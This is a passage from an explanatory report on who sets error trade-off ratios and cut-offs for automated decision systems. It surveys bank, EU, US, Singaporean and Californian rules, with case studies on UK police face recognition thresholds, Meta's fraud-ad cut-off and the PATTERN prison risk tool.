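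This does not mean the agency should adopt the figure. The method assumes that the decision-makers were minimising some sensible mixture of harms, but they may have been prejudiced or in a hurry. It also relies on accurate records. Suppose the records show that one claim in eleven at the cut-off was fraudulent, but half of those "frauds" were honest mistakes on the form. The true share is then one in 22, and the caseworkers' real ratio was 21. An agency that trusted the records would be as harsh as the caseworkers were, while believing that its ratio was ten.

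A ratio inferred from past decisions can perpetuate injustice, as pretrial detention shows. A court that detains people with a 2.5 per cent chance of a violent offence is in effect treating one such offence as equal in harm to 39 needless detentions. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts give too little weight to the suffering of detainees, who are disproportionately black, brown and poor. Stevenson adds that a judge who releases a future attacker may face hostile press coverage or lose their job, while hardly anybody notices a needless detention. If a city tuned its software to match such decisions, it would build the judges' bias and fear of publicity into an official ratio. The city would also struggle to check the result because, as Wheeler points out, nobody can observe whether a detained person would have offended.

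Inferring a ratio from past decisions is more useful for finding faults in them than for choosing a ratio. If the agency found that its caseworkers had used a ratio of 6 in the south and 15 in the north, it would have to explain the difference or correct it.

### When people refuse to trade

All these methods assume that some number of wrongful suspensions is as bad as one missed fraud. Many people reject this. Stevenson and Mayson open their article by asking how many people the state should lock up to prevent one crime. They expect some readers to answer "None!", reasoning that the state may never imprison a responsible adult for something she has not yet done.

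This refusal can rest on a right. If an honest claimant is entitled to her payment until someone has shown that she cheated, savings elsewhere do not justify stopping it. The refusal can also rest on the belief that many small losses cannot add up to one grave loss, so that no number of taxpayers losing a thirtieth of a penny each is as bad as one family losing its home. That belief is less persuasive when the money lost to fraud would otherwise have paid another family's rent.

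Other people doubt that there is any common scale. Suppose an official cannot say whether an eviction is worse than a £50,000 fraud. If she considered them equally bad, she would consider a £50,100 fraud worse than the eviction. But she still cannot say which is worse, so she did not consider them equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they call values that cannot be ranked in this way *incommensurable*. If she has to give a precise ratio in a survey, she will give a number that she has no reason to stand by.

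One answer is that every cut-off implies a ratio between the harms, so the agency is trading one against the other whether it admits it or not. That is true of the agency's behaviour, but it does not prove that the harms are comparable or the trade permissible. Stevenson and Mayson argue more practically that governments already confine people to prevent harm, as in quarantine, and could hardly function otherwise. Common practice can be wrong, but anyone who rejects every such trade has to say what governments should do instead.

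A hard limit is the natural response to an objection based on rights. The agency could promise never to stop a payment before hearing from the claimant. It would then use the ratio only to choose which claims to investigate. A mistaken investigation would take up an honest claimant's time and worry her, but it would not stop the payments she needs for rent. Limits work best on actions that the agency controls, such as holding a hearing. The agency cannot guarantee that it will never wrongly suspend anyone unless it suspends nobody.

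### Using a range

People who cannot settle on an exact ratio can often rule some out. Suppose the agency's managers, taxpayers and claimants' groups agree that the right figure is between five and twenty, and that no hard limit forbids suspension. With the original model, the agency would suspend the same 247 claims and pay the same 9,135 or so at any ratio in that range. The choice of ratio would affect only the remaining 618 claims, about 6 per cent of the total, of which 53 are fraudulent. If it has the staff, the agency could keep paying these claimants while an investigator looks at their files.

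If it must choose a single cut-off, it can look for one that does tolerably well whichever ratio is right. The table shows how much net benefit each of three cut-offs loses compared with the best cut-off for each ratio, expressed as a number of frauds.

| Cut-off | Loss if the right ratio is 5 | Loss if it is 10 | Loss if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0 | 8 | 25 |
| 9.1% | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| 4.8% | 60 | 11 | 0 |

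The 9.1 per cent cut-off never loses more than the equivalent of 12 frauds, while the lowest one could lose 60. Decision theorists call the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst loss *minimax regret*. The 9.1 per cent cut-off also has the smallest worst loss if the agency measures losses in wrongful suspensions instead of frauds. Claimants' groups would still prefer a higher cut-off and some taxpayers a lower one, but this setting would not be disastrous by either side's standards.

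The best compromise depends on the range of ratios considered. If a minister insisted on including a ratio of 100, the compromise would move towards suspending more people, so anyone who wants a lower cut-off has an incentive to propose an extreme figure. The agency should therefore ask for evidence at both ends of the range, such as a survey of what a missed payment does to claimants or an estimate of what a typical fraud costs other people on the benefit. No compromise of this kind will satisfy someone who believes that no amount of fraud prevention can justify stopping an honest person's rent money, and that person would accept only the hard limit.

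## Who has the authority to set it now?

Managers, taxpayers and claimants' groups can all propose a trade-off ratio, but under most current rules only the organisation that builds or runs the system has the authority to adopt one. Lawmakers and supervisors ban some uses and require procedures such as impact assessments for others, but they seldom decide how much harm a system may do to achieve its purpose.

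### Banks and their boards

Finance has the most detailed rules about who sets risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, published its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* in 2013. It had found in 2011 that few institutions had a risk appetite framework that managers and supervisors could measure and act on.

The principles define risk appetite much as the ISO vocabulary does, but limit it to the amount of risk the institution can bear. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer write a risk appetite statement, and the board of directors approves it. Managers then divide the total into limits for each line of business. The framework excludes the models that measure risk, just as the benefits agency's cut-off is separate from its fraud model.

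Suppose a bank screens card payments for fraud. Its board accepts fraud losses of up to £50 million a year, and the chief risk officer allots £10 million of that to cards. The card team looks for a cut-off that keeps losses under £10 million while blocking as few legitimate payments as possible. If the board has also limited wrongly blocked payments to one in 2,000, the team may find that no cut-off meets both limits. It could then look for a better model or ask for spare allowance from another line of business, which the principles permit if the bank stays within its overall appetite. If neither works, the board has to accept more fraud losses or more wrongly blocked payments.

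Capital and liquidity rules restrict how much risk a bank's board can accept, and under the principles, the bank's obligations to depositors and other customers are part of the same ceiling. Supervisors should check board minutes, where appropriate, for signs that directors rubber-stamped a proposal from management. Under the principles, banks should not base their risk limits strictly on what their peers do or simply adopt the regulatory maximum.

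Customers have no vote on a bank's risk appetite. The bank must take their interests "into account", and its risk appetite statement should cover the risk of treating them badly. But the principles suggest setting risk limits mainly in terms of earnings, capital and liquidity, so customers' losses can be left out, as claimants' losses can under the ISO definition of risk.

### Looser guidance in the United States

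On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies gave American banks more freedom over how they manage their models by replacing guidance from 2011. Under the old guidance, regulators expected directors to ensure that the risk from models stayed within the board's tolerance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions neither a bank's board of directors nor risk appetite, and makes each bank responsible for adopting practices that suit its own risks.

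Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies also withdrew several related texts. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a 1997 guide for examining credit-scoring models among them.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using models. This definition fits a bank's lost income better than the losses of creditworthy applicants it turns away. Those applicants have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending.

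The guidance notes that a sound model can be dangerous if a bank misuses it. It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough standing to bring about changes. Such experts could question a badly chosen cut-off, but the guidance gives them no measure of how much harm to customers is too much.

It also leaves out generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as too new and fast-changing. It would therefore not cover the AI agent that Nagaraj and Lee simulated, which could move customers' money, and the bank would have to decide for itself what controls the agent needed.

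### Singapore names the board

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, to all forms of AI, including AI agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS expects the board and senior management to set a clear risk appetite for AI. They can use existing committees to oversee it.

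An institution also remains accountable for AI that it buys. If it cannot bring the risks of a supplier's system within its risk appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that system. The institution can tell when a system exceeds its appetite only if it has stated what that appetite is.

The guidelines focus more on customers than the American guidance does. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that MAS expects stricter controls on AI that decides on credit or insurance, because it may unfairly deny people services. A basic policy is enough for uses such as proofreading emails, where a failure is unlikely to do serious harm. The board still decides how many unfair refusals are acceptable.

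None of this applies yet. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and capability by 7 October 2028. Anyone could comment on the draft guidelines during a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026, but customers get no say in their own bank's setting.

### The European AI Act

In the European Union, lawmakers have made part of the decision. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and lists others as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so it would probably cover the agency's program. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls this sorting an abstract assessment of risk, which leaves part of the concrete assessment to the provider or operator.

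The crucial provision for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires that the risk remaining after safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. It does not specify who makes that judgment. Other parts of the Act make the provider responsible for meeting the requirement, and for most of the listed uses, including benefits, the provider checks its own compliance. The software company would therefore decide whether the remaining risk to claimants was acceptable. If it decided the risk was too high, it would have to add safeguards or give up the product.

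The company must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is "technically feasible". It must then add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give operators information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The company could block very low cut-offs or warn the agency how many honest claimants each one would affect. It cannot hire investigators for the agency, so the harm from an 11-month wait for a review may be largely outside its duties.

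The EU AI Act does not give a number for acceptable risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft law, uses a definition under which a risk is acceptable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society". It adds that where to set such thresholds is an open problem in AI ethics. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that the Commission had still not presented a specific method for calculating risk. Providers must therefore judge what society would accept, with little guidance from the institutions that represent it.

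A public authority can overrule the provider later. If it finds that a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order changes even if the system complies with the Act. But the authority must first learn about the harm, which is harder when wrongly suspended claimants do not know that a program flagged them.

These duties do not apply yet either. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

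### The dispute over Article 9

Scholars have criticised Article 9 since the Commission proposed it in 2021. The first version required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this approach unworkable. Read literally, the requirement would forbid every setting that stops any fraud, because the benefits agency can rule out wrongful suspensions only by suspending nobody.

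Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have made reasonableness, costs and benefits part of the judgement. They also wanted more guidance from regulators and more involvement from stakeholders. They accepted that providers would make these judgements, but wanted the judgements to have clearer criteria and more public legitimacy.

The final Act meets some of these objections by covering only "relevant" residual risk that a provider can reasonably reduce, whereas the proposal covered "any" residual risk. But "technically feasible" has much the same problem as "as far as possible", because suspending nobody is always technically feasible. Article 9 gives no method for weighing a system's benefits against its harms. It also omits the proposal's requirement, reproduced in the paper's appendix, that providers tell operators which residual risks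 they had judged acceptable, although providers must still supply other information about risks.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) question the idea behind the provision in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*. They argue that the EU takes a simplistic view of trust by treating AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. On this argument, if a software company approved a benefits program, that would not give claimants a good reason to trust the agency that uses it. Their trust might depend more on how the agency has treated them before and on whether it corrects its mistakes.

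Other scholars try to give "acceptable" a firmer meaning. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the term with precaution, proportionality and the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this last principle requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

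Suppose the agency uses a trade-off ratio of ten, so it suspends 472 claims, 356 of them honest. The software company could add a step that requires a phone call before each suspension. If a call costs £20 and always clears an honest claimant, the calls cost £9,440, or about £27 for each wrongful suspension they prevent. The company could hardly claim that £27 was grossly disproportionate to the harm of a missed rent payment. The principle still requires somebody to put a value on that harm, but almost any sensible value would justify the calls here. The principle is less useful for choosing between cut-offs of 9.1 and 4.8 per cent, where reasonable people disagree about the values.

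The critics are right that Article 9 leaves private firms to judge what the public should have to put up with. Lawmakers have banned some uses, and authorities can intervene after a system goes into use, but usually nobody outside the firm has to approve its judgement beforehand.

### What European operators must do

The agency still chooses the cut-off, within any limits that the software's provider sets. Article 26 of the Act requires the agency to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the agency has reason to think that the system threatens people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. An agency that changed the system in ways the provider had not planned for could itself become a provider and take on all the duties of one. The provider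 can therefore give the agency more or less freedom by specifying which cut-offs its product allows.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private firms such as lenders that score borrowers, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The agency would have to describe who the system is likely to affect, what harm it might do them, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The agency would then have to notify an authority of the results, but would not need its approval.

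An assessment could meet the requirements of Article 27 of the EU AI Act without mentioning a trade-off ratio or the expected number of wrongful suspensions. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it. Claimants have a right to know that the agency uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but no right to help choose the cut-off.

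### American agencies and Californian businesses

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) helps organisations identify and rank risks but states that it does not prescribe how much risk they should tolerate. NIST recognises that laws, industry norms and communities can influence risk tolerance, and that it may change over time. It advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks, but leaves them to decide which risks are unacceptable.

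Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, sets stricter rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, which would include most decisions to stop a benefit. An agency that uses such a system must test it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. The agency must also document its formal acceptance of the remaining risk in the impact assessment.

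An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". On the first ground, the officer compares one harm to the public with another. On the second, the officer, who works for the agency, weighs the agency's own operations against the protection of the people its decisions affect. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least find out that it has waived a safeguard.

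The memorandum gives affected people a larger role than most of the other rules do. Agencies should, where appropriate, seek public feedback and let people appeal against decisions that harm them. An appeal can restore one claimant's payment, and feedback might persuade an agency to raise the cut-off for everyone, but neither obliges the agency to raise it.

California requires businesses to compare harm with benefit more directly. Its privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, require many businesses to complete a risk assessment before using personal information in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy. This includes using automated systems to make important decisions about jobs, housing or loans. The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit a use if the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits to them, the business, other stakeholders and the public.

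The business itself weighs the benefits against the privacy risks, and its own gains count as benefits. It has to record who reviewed or approved the assessment, and someone with authority over the decision must take part. It may consult the people affected but does not have to. The regulations do not assign weights to the benefits and risks, so an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically could honestly conclude that its savings outweigh the applicants' loss of privacy. The regulations apply to businesses, not public agencies, so they would not cover the benefits agency even if it were in California.

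### Developers of the most capable models

Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models write their own thresholds for dangerous systems. Most are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as giving a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. They specify when the company should add safeguards, but not how large a chance of disaster it accepts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is too much and use that to choose their capability thresholds. It still recommends basing most decisions on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster.

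The companies can also change their rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company did not need a regulator's permission to make this change. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and justify any material change, but it lets them set the thresholds.

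### The rules compared

| Regime | Who decides | What constrains the choice | Do affected people have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board principles (2013) | The board approves a statement that senior managers develop | Capital rules, independent assessment and supervisors | No, but the bank must take customers' interests into account |
| US guidance on bank models (April 2026) | Each bank | Other laws and action against unsafe practices; the guidance itself is not enforceable | No |
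| MAS guidelines (from October 2027) | The board and senior management | Supervision, with stricter controls for credit and insurance | Only through the public consultation on the guidelines |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027 for listed uses) | The provider | Bans on some uses, a fixed order of safeguards and later action by authorities | Article 9 does not require it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 (same start date for listed uses) | The operator, within the provider's instructions | Monitoring and, for some operators, a rights assessment | They receive notice; consultation is optional |
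| NIST framework (2023) | Each organisation | Nothing binding, because the framework is voluntary | The organisation decides |
| US federal agencies (memorandum of April 2025) | The agency; its chief AI officer can waive safeguards | Minimum safeguards, written reasons and reports on waivers | Through feedback and appeals, where appropriate |
| California privacy regulations (from January 2026) | The business | A recorded comparison of privacy risks with benefits | Only if the business consults them |
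| Developers of the most capable models | The developer | Its own policy and, in California, a duty to publish and justify changes | No general right |

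## What have operators done when they set it themselves?

Current rules mostly leave the setting to whoever builds or runs the system, and few operators publish what they choose. Three choices have become public in some detail. British police chiefs changed the cut-off for matching photographs of suspects, Meta decided how sure it had to be of fraud before banning an advertiser, and US officials changed the threshold below which a federal prisoner counted as a minimum risk. Journalists revealed all three decisions, which the operators had not announced.

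### Photographs on the Police National Database

UK police can search about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take when they detain someone at a police station. An officer can submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, to the Police National Database. Software from the firm Cognitec scores how closely each custody photograph resembles the picture and returns those that score above a cut-off. A trained operator and then an investigator must check the faces and look for other evidence before anyone acts. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software reports about 25,000 searches a month.

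If the person in the picture has no photograph in the database, every face the search returns belongs to someone else. A wrong match therefore puts at risk the people whose photographs police hold. One of them could become a suspect because she resembles a stranger at somebody's front door. In HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which announced the police inspectorate's report of November 2026, inspectors said police held some photographs that they should have deleted under existing rules.

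The main evidence on errors is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Scaled to 1,000 searches of each kind, the results were as follows:

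| Cut-off | Searches that find the right person, per 1,000 for people in the database | Searches that return someone else, per 1,000 for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.80 would find 16 more people and produce 25 more searches that return only wrong faces. Lowering it again to 0.75 would find 5 more people and produce 104 more of those searches, or about 21 for each extra person found. Lowering it from there to 0.70 would produce 65 for each extra person. A wrong face that an operator dismisses in a minute does little harm, so police could reasonably accept several for each suspect found, provided the checking works.

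The wrong faces also fell very unevenly on different groups:

| Group | Wrong face returned at 0.80 | Wrong face returned at 0.75 | Person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 90.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 90.5% |

At a cut-off of 0.90, the software returned no wrong faces for any group, but it was better at finding Asian people than white people, and better at finding white people than Black people. With a high cut-off, people in the database no longer face unequal risks of being wrongly matched, but the chance of finding the person police are looking for still differs by group.

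The laboratory's database, unlike a real one, held equal numbers from each group. The laboratory notes that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the software, so it recalculated the results for searches that match national arrest figures. Black women make up about 1 per cent of arrests in these six groups but would account for 9 per cent of the wrong faces at the top of the list when the cut-off is 0.70. White men make up 69 per cent of arrests and would account for 29 per cent of those wrong faces.

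### The higher cut-off and its reversal

The Home Office commissioned the tests in the winter of 2023. It received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026). Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a cut-off high enough to reduce the bias significantly.

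According to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of the inspectorate's report in the trade publication Biometric Update, the council told chief constables of the higher cut-off in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey, who saw the council's documents, date the reversal to the month after the order. They found that the share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent with the higher cut-off. The council recorded that the change had greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

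At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56 to 14 per cent would cut searches with a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. A potential match may be the wrong person, and Biometric Update reports that the higher cut-off reduced both false and successful matches, but the council's percentages do not separate the two. On the laboratory's photographs, even a cut-off of 0.90 would have lost fewer than one true match in ten. Those photographs were generally good, though, and a blurred still from a shop camera is likely to score lower against the right face, so forces may well have lost many more true matches than the test suggests.

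Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. That may be true for poor photographs, at least with this software, but it seems not to be for clear ones, because at a cut-off of 0.85 the software found 97.4 per cent of people and returned a wrong face in only 0.2 per cent of the other searches.

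The benefit that the reversal restored is hard to measure. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees Police Scotland's use of biometric data, counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the database, or 1.5 per cent. Practice may differ elsewhere, but if other forces had similar results, most potential matches produced no lead. Two years after the reversal, inspectors found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from these searches. One match can still solve a rape or a murder, and poor records do not prove that the searches achieve little, but the council gave up a measured reduction in bias for a benefit that forces could not quantify.

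Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off is now in use. The Home Office's summary puts the rate of true matches at the operational setting at over 99 per cent. This suggests a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower, where the software reached that rate in the laboratory's table. At those cut-offs, at least 2.7 per cent of searches for people outside the database returned someone else. The summary gives no corresponding figure for wrong matches, only a mention of "a limited set of circumstances" in which the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups.

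According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, one chief constable sets the cut-off for every force on the council's behalf, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The cut-off's stated purpose is to "balance" equitability against the operational need to find true matches. Without knowing the cut-off or the expected errors, nobody outside the police can judge whether the balance is reasonable.

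### How well people check the matches

The Home Office's main defence of the lower cut-off is that software never decides alone. If operators and investigators reliably reject wrong faces, a longer list takes up police time but does little harm to anyone on it.

Inspectors found the checking weaker than this defence requires. Biometric Update reports that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, and that about a third of officers did not know that a match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. The survey covered only 13 per cent of eligible users, so the share among all eligible users may differ.

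LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports a small number of cases of officers relying too heavily on the software and taking inappropriate action. Forces are supposed to audit at least 1 per cent of their search records. Only two had audited the required number and ten had audited more, while 22 had submitted incomplete figures or none. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and in two others the auditor had no access to the database.

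These gaps make the harm difficult to count. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says face recognition led to the wrongful arrests of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer whose case reached court. Its statement does not show that a lower cut-off caused either arrest.

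Forces had told the council about their lost leads within weeks, but the public didn't learn about the bias until 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The reversal became public the following week in an article by Wilding and Boffey. The data protection regulator had heard about the bias only shortly before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

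The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. A better model would ease the conflict the council faced, but the inspectorate's deadline for the new national system is December 2027. In its response to the inspection, Big Brother Watch accuses police of still using the old software at biased settings.

### Live cameras

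British police also use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers. A wrong match can lead to a stop within minutes. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says the Metropolitan Police detained him for 30 minutes after a wrong match, and he brought a legal case against the force.

| Force | Software | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | NEC NeoFace | 0.60, then 0.64 from July 2024 |
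| South Wales Police | NEC NeoFace | 0.64 |
| Essex Police | Corsight Apollo 4 | 0.55 |

The London and Welsh cut-offs are based on an earlier National Physical Laboratory test. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at 0.60, but more wrong matches of Black people at the only slightly lower settings of 0.58 and 0.56. The laboratory now recommends 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted that figure, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

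The laboratory warns that scores from different software are not comparable, so Essex's lower cut-off of 0.55 does not necessarily mean its setting is more permissive. Essex overlooked this when its impact assessment promised a cut-off of "0.6 or above" to keep wrong matches equal across groups. It took that number from the test of NEC's software, which it does not use. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports the mistake, along with two later tests of the Corsight software that Essex uses.

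The first, by the National Physical Laboratory (2026), found that the software recognised 89 per cent of people on the watchlist. It wrongly matched about one in 5,700 people who were not on the list when the list had 18,000 people, and one in 57,000 when it had 1,800. The length of the watchlist is therefore a second setting. At the same cut-off, if 57,000 people who were not on the list walked past, the police could expect about ten wrong alerts with the long list and one with the short list.

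Researchers at the University of Cambridge tested the Essex system with paid actors and found that it identified only 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist. Wrong identifications were extremely rare. The laboratory had reused photographs from its earlier test, so its figure of 89 per cent may be weak evidence of how many people the cameras would recognise in a street.

Forces can lower these cut-offs without asking a judge. South Wales requires a full rationale for doing so. Suffolk, which uses the same software and cut-off as Essex, lets the officer who authorises a deployment go below 0.55 if the case justifies it. The force's example, quoted by PoliticsHome, is a search for suspects just after a terrorist attack. Lowering the cut-off then is sound in principle, because missing a suspect would be much worse than usual. But the officer deciding would be under intense pressure to find somebody,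 and the extra wrong matches may mainly affect one group.

In February 2026 Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live cameras. Known error rates are low. Of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. These figures do not include wanted people the cameras missed.

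So police seem more cautious with live cameras than with the database. One possible reason is that a wrongly matched passer-by knows officers have stopped him and can complain or sue, whereas a person whose photograph appears in a list of search results usually never finds out. Live cameras have also drawn more public attention, which could make police more cautious.

### Meta's fraudulent advertisers

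Meta uses software to estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers only if this estimate reached 95 per cent. Meta charged suspected fraudsters below that cut-off more for their advertisements.

If the probabilities are accurate, a cut-off of 95 per cent treats one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as one missed fraud (0.95/0.05). One reason for a high cut-off is that a ban could ruin a small business that finds its customers on Facebook. But one fraudulent advertiser can reach a very large number of people, and Meta could reduce the harm of a wrongful ban by reviewing appeals quickly. The ratio of 19 also assumes that the only alternative to a ban is to do nothing. The higher price may deter some fraudsters, which makes it less harmful to leave them on the platform.

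Reuters also reported that in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million of the $90 billion it earned in the first half of the year. Meta reportedly capped its own lost revenue rather than the harm from fraud, and stopped as much fraud as that cap allowed. According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the advertisements most likely to be scams. On those figures, the team could give up only about 4 per cent of six months' revenue from these advertisements.

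Meta appears to have used a more lenient setting for large advertisers. Reuters reported that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep their accounts.

Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard limit. An internal estimate had put revenue from scams and banned goods at about 10 per cent of Meta's 2024 total, which he called "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that the higher prices were meant to make suspected fraudsters lose advertising auctions, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. He added that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

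If that fall is right, Meta did reduce the harm, and the documents included targets for cutting the share of revenue from such advertisements. But the reply does not resolve the objection to the 95 per cent cut-off, and the losses still fell on people who bought fake products or handed over their savings, while Meta kept the advertising fee.

### Risk categories in US federal prisons

The First Step Act, a 2018 law, required the US Justice Department to assess how likely each federal prisoner was to reoffend. The department's tool, PATTERN, adds up points for factors such as age and criminal history and uses the total to place the prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category.

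The cut-off for the "minimum" category became important in spring 2020, as Covid-19 spread through the prisons. Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to move vulnerable prisoners to home confinement, but not to give priority to anyone above that category. In May, ProPublica reported that officials had quietly tightened the cut-off, so fewer prisoners qualified. A prisoner could therefore lose priority even if his behaviour and the evidence about him had not changed.

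The stricter line reflected caution about crime but gave too little weight to the risk of infection. Prisoners bore that risk and had no say in the change. Later reviews for the Justice Department found errors in the tool and uneven accuracy across racial groups, and in 2022 the department adopted a revised version with new cut-offs. The 2020 line is therefore a poor guide to how the bureau ranks prisoners today.

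### Who notices what, and when

In the police case, the operator learned of lost benefits much faster than of harm. An investigator whose search returns nothing knows immediately and can tell a superior the same day, but a woman whose face appears in the results for a crime in another city does not know and so cannot report it. Similarly, Meta could calculate how much revenue it would lose from a ban before imposing it, while the victims' losses appeared in their own bank accounts rather than Meta's.

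The prison case fits less well, because the government earns nothing by keeping people in prison. But officials may have feared being blamed if someone they released early committed a crime, as judges may when they release a defendant before trial. Even conscientious officials who respond to the complaints they receive will tend to move a setting in favour of whoever complains first.

The cases support that explanation, but they don't establish how often it applies, because they became public when journalists thought them worth exposing. An operator that raised its cut-off to protect people and left it there would seldom make the news.

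Even the police have made some cautious choices. The chiefs' council raised the database cut-off when it learned of the bias, although it soon gave way, and the Metropolitan Police raised its cut-off for live cameras from 0.60 to 0.64. Essex went further and stopped using its cameras.

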